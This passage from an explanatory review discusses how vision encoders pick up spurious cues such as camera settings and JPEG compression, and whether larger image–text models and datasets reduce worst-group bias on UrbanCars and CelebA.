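CLIP stands out, but SigLIP and MoCo-v3 are nearly equal. The encoders also differ in size, training data and augmentation, so the table can't show which difference matters. Ramos and colleagues suspected augmentation, because image–text models usually train without the strong distortions that self-supervised methods need.

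Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, found another reason, which is that camera settings correlate with what captions describe. They examined about 40 million images from LAION that still had their camera data, and sorted the captions into 6,238 topics. Photographs with captions about football, for instance, tend to have longer focal lengths than those with captions about plots of land. Traces of the lens in an image can therefore help an encoder match it to its caption, even if the caption doesn't mention the lens.

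To test whether such correlations cause the problem, they built three training sets of 6.4 million images each, with stronger (0.40), natural (0.26) and weaker (0.17) correlations between topic and camera settings, on a scale from 0 to 1. They trained encoders on each set with CLIP's loss.

They then tested whether each encoder, given a photograph from one type of camera, could find a photograph of the same scene from the other type. The wrong options were either all from the first type or all from the second. An encoder that ignored the camera would do equally well in both cases. The gap in performance was consistently larger after training on stronger correlations and tended to be smaller after training on weaker ones. The encoders trained on the weakest correlations were also the best at recognising objects. A readout for the camera settings themselves gave less clear results.

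The effect also appears outside contrastive training. Stojnić and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on ImageNet after linking JPEG settings to classes. The stronger the link, the more the classifiers relied on compression, and the better a readout could predict other properties, such as resizing and camera make.

DINO-type encoders are less sensitive because they have no captions or labels to predict, but the traces can still help them match two views of one image. Adding colour distortion, blur and greyscale conversion to the training of a supervised ResNet-50 reduced the camera effect from 3.5 points to 1.6, and lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 78.2% to 77.3%. So the augmentations that protect SimCLR from colour shortcuts also seem to help against cues that people might not think to look for. A linear layer added after training to hide JPEG settings reduced the camera effect to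 2.3 points, although it was trained without camera data.

### Do larger models and datasets help?

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) is the largest comparison so far. It tests the zero-shot accuracy of 194 public image–text models, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, on ImageNet, CelebA and UrbanCars. UrbanCars contains composite images of city and country cars with two spurious cues, the background and a nearby object such as a traffic light or a cow. A model has to avoid relying on either cue to do well on the worst group.

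| | ImageNet, accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Rank correlation with size of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Mean change when only model size increases | +2.6 points | −0.6 points | −4.2 points |

The last row comes from 26 comparisons between models that differ only in size. On UrbanCars, the larger model did better in 12 of them and worse in 13, so the lack of any reliable gain matters more than the average decline. Two models with about 83% accuracy on ImageNet scored 86.4% and 31.2% on the worst group of UrbanCars, the second well below the 50% expected from guessing.

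Larger models seem to improve mainly where the context helps. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when both cues agreed with the type of car and 0.16 when both conflicted with it. The correlation between training data size and accuracy was almost equal in the same two cases, at 0.53 and 0.54.

These findings partly contradict those of Wang and colleagues, who found that larger CLIP models had smaller drops on CounterAnimal and that more data didn't reliably help. The difference may come from the range of dataset sizes. Wang and colleagues compared sets of hundreds of millions of pairs or more, while Sarridis and colleagues included some with as few as 13 million, from which models learned very little. Prompt wording also affects the results, since using 80 prompt templates instead of one raised the correlation between model size and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars from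 0.05 to 0.19.

Both groups recommend carefully filtered data. Sarridis and colleagues report that models trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered set, averaged 78.7% worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, while those trained on an unfiltered set of similar size averaged 54.1%. They attribute the whole gap to curation, but DFNDR-2B also adds training signals to the filtered pairs, and the models trained on the two sets differ in design. The DataComp project offers a closer comparison, with filtered and unfiltered sets of a billion pairs from the same source. Models trained on either set averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars. On CelebA, models trained on the filtered set scored 81.1%, compared with 52.7% for the unfiltered set, but they were also far more accurate on ImageNet, so part of that lead may come from better recognition.
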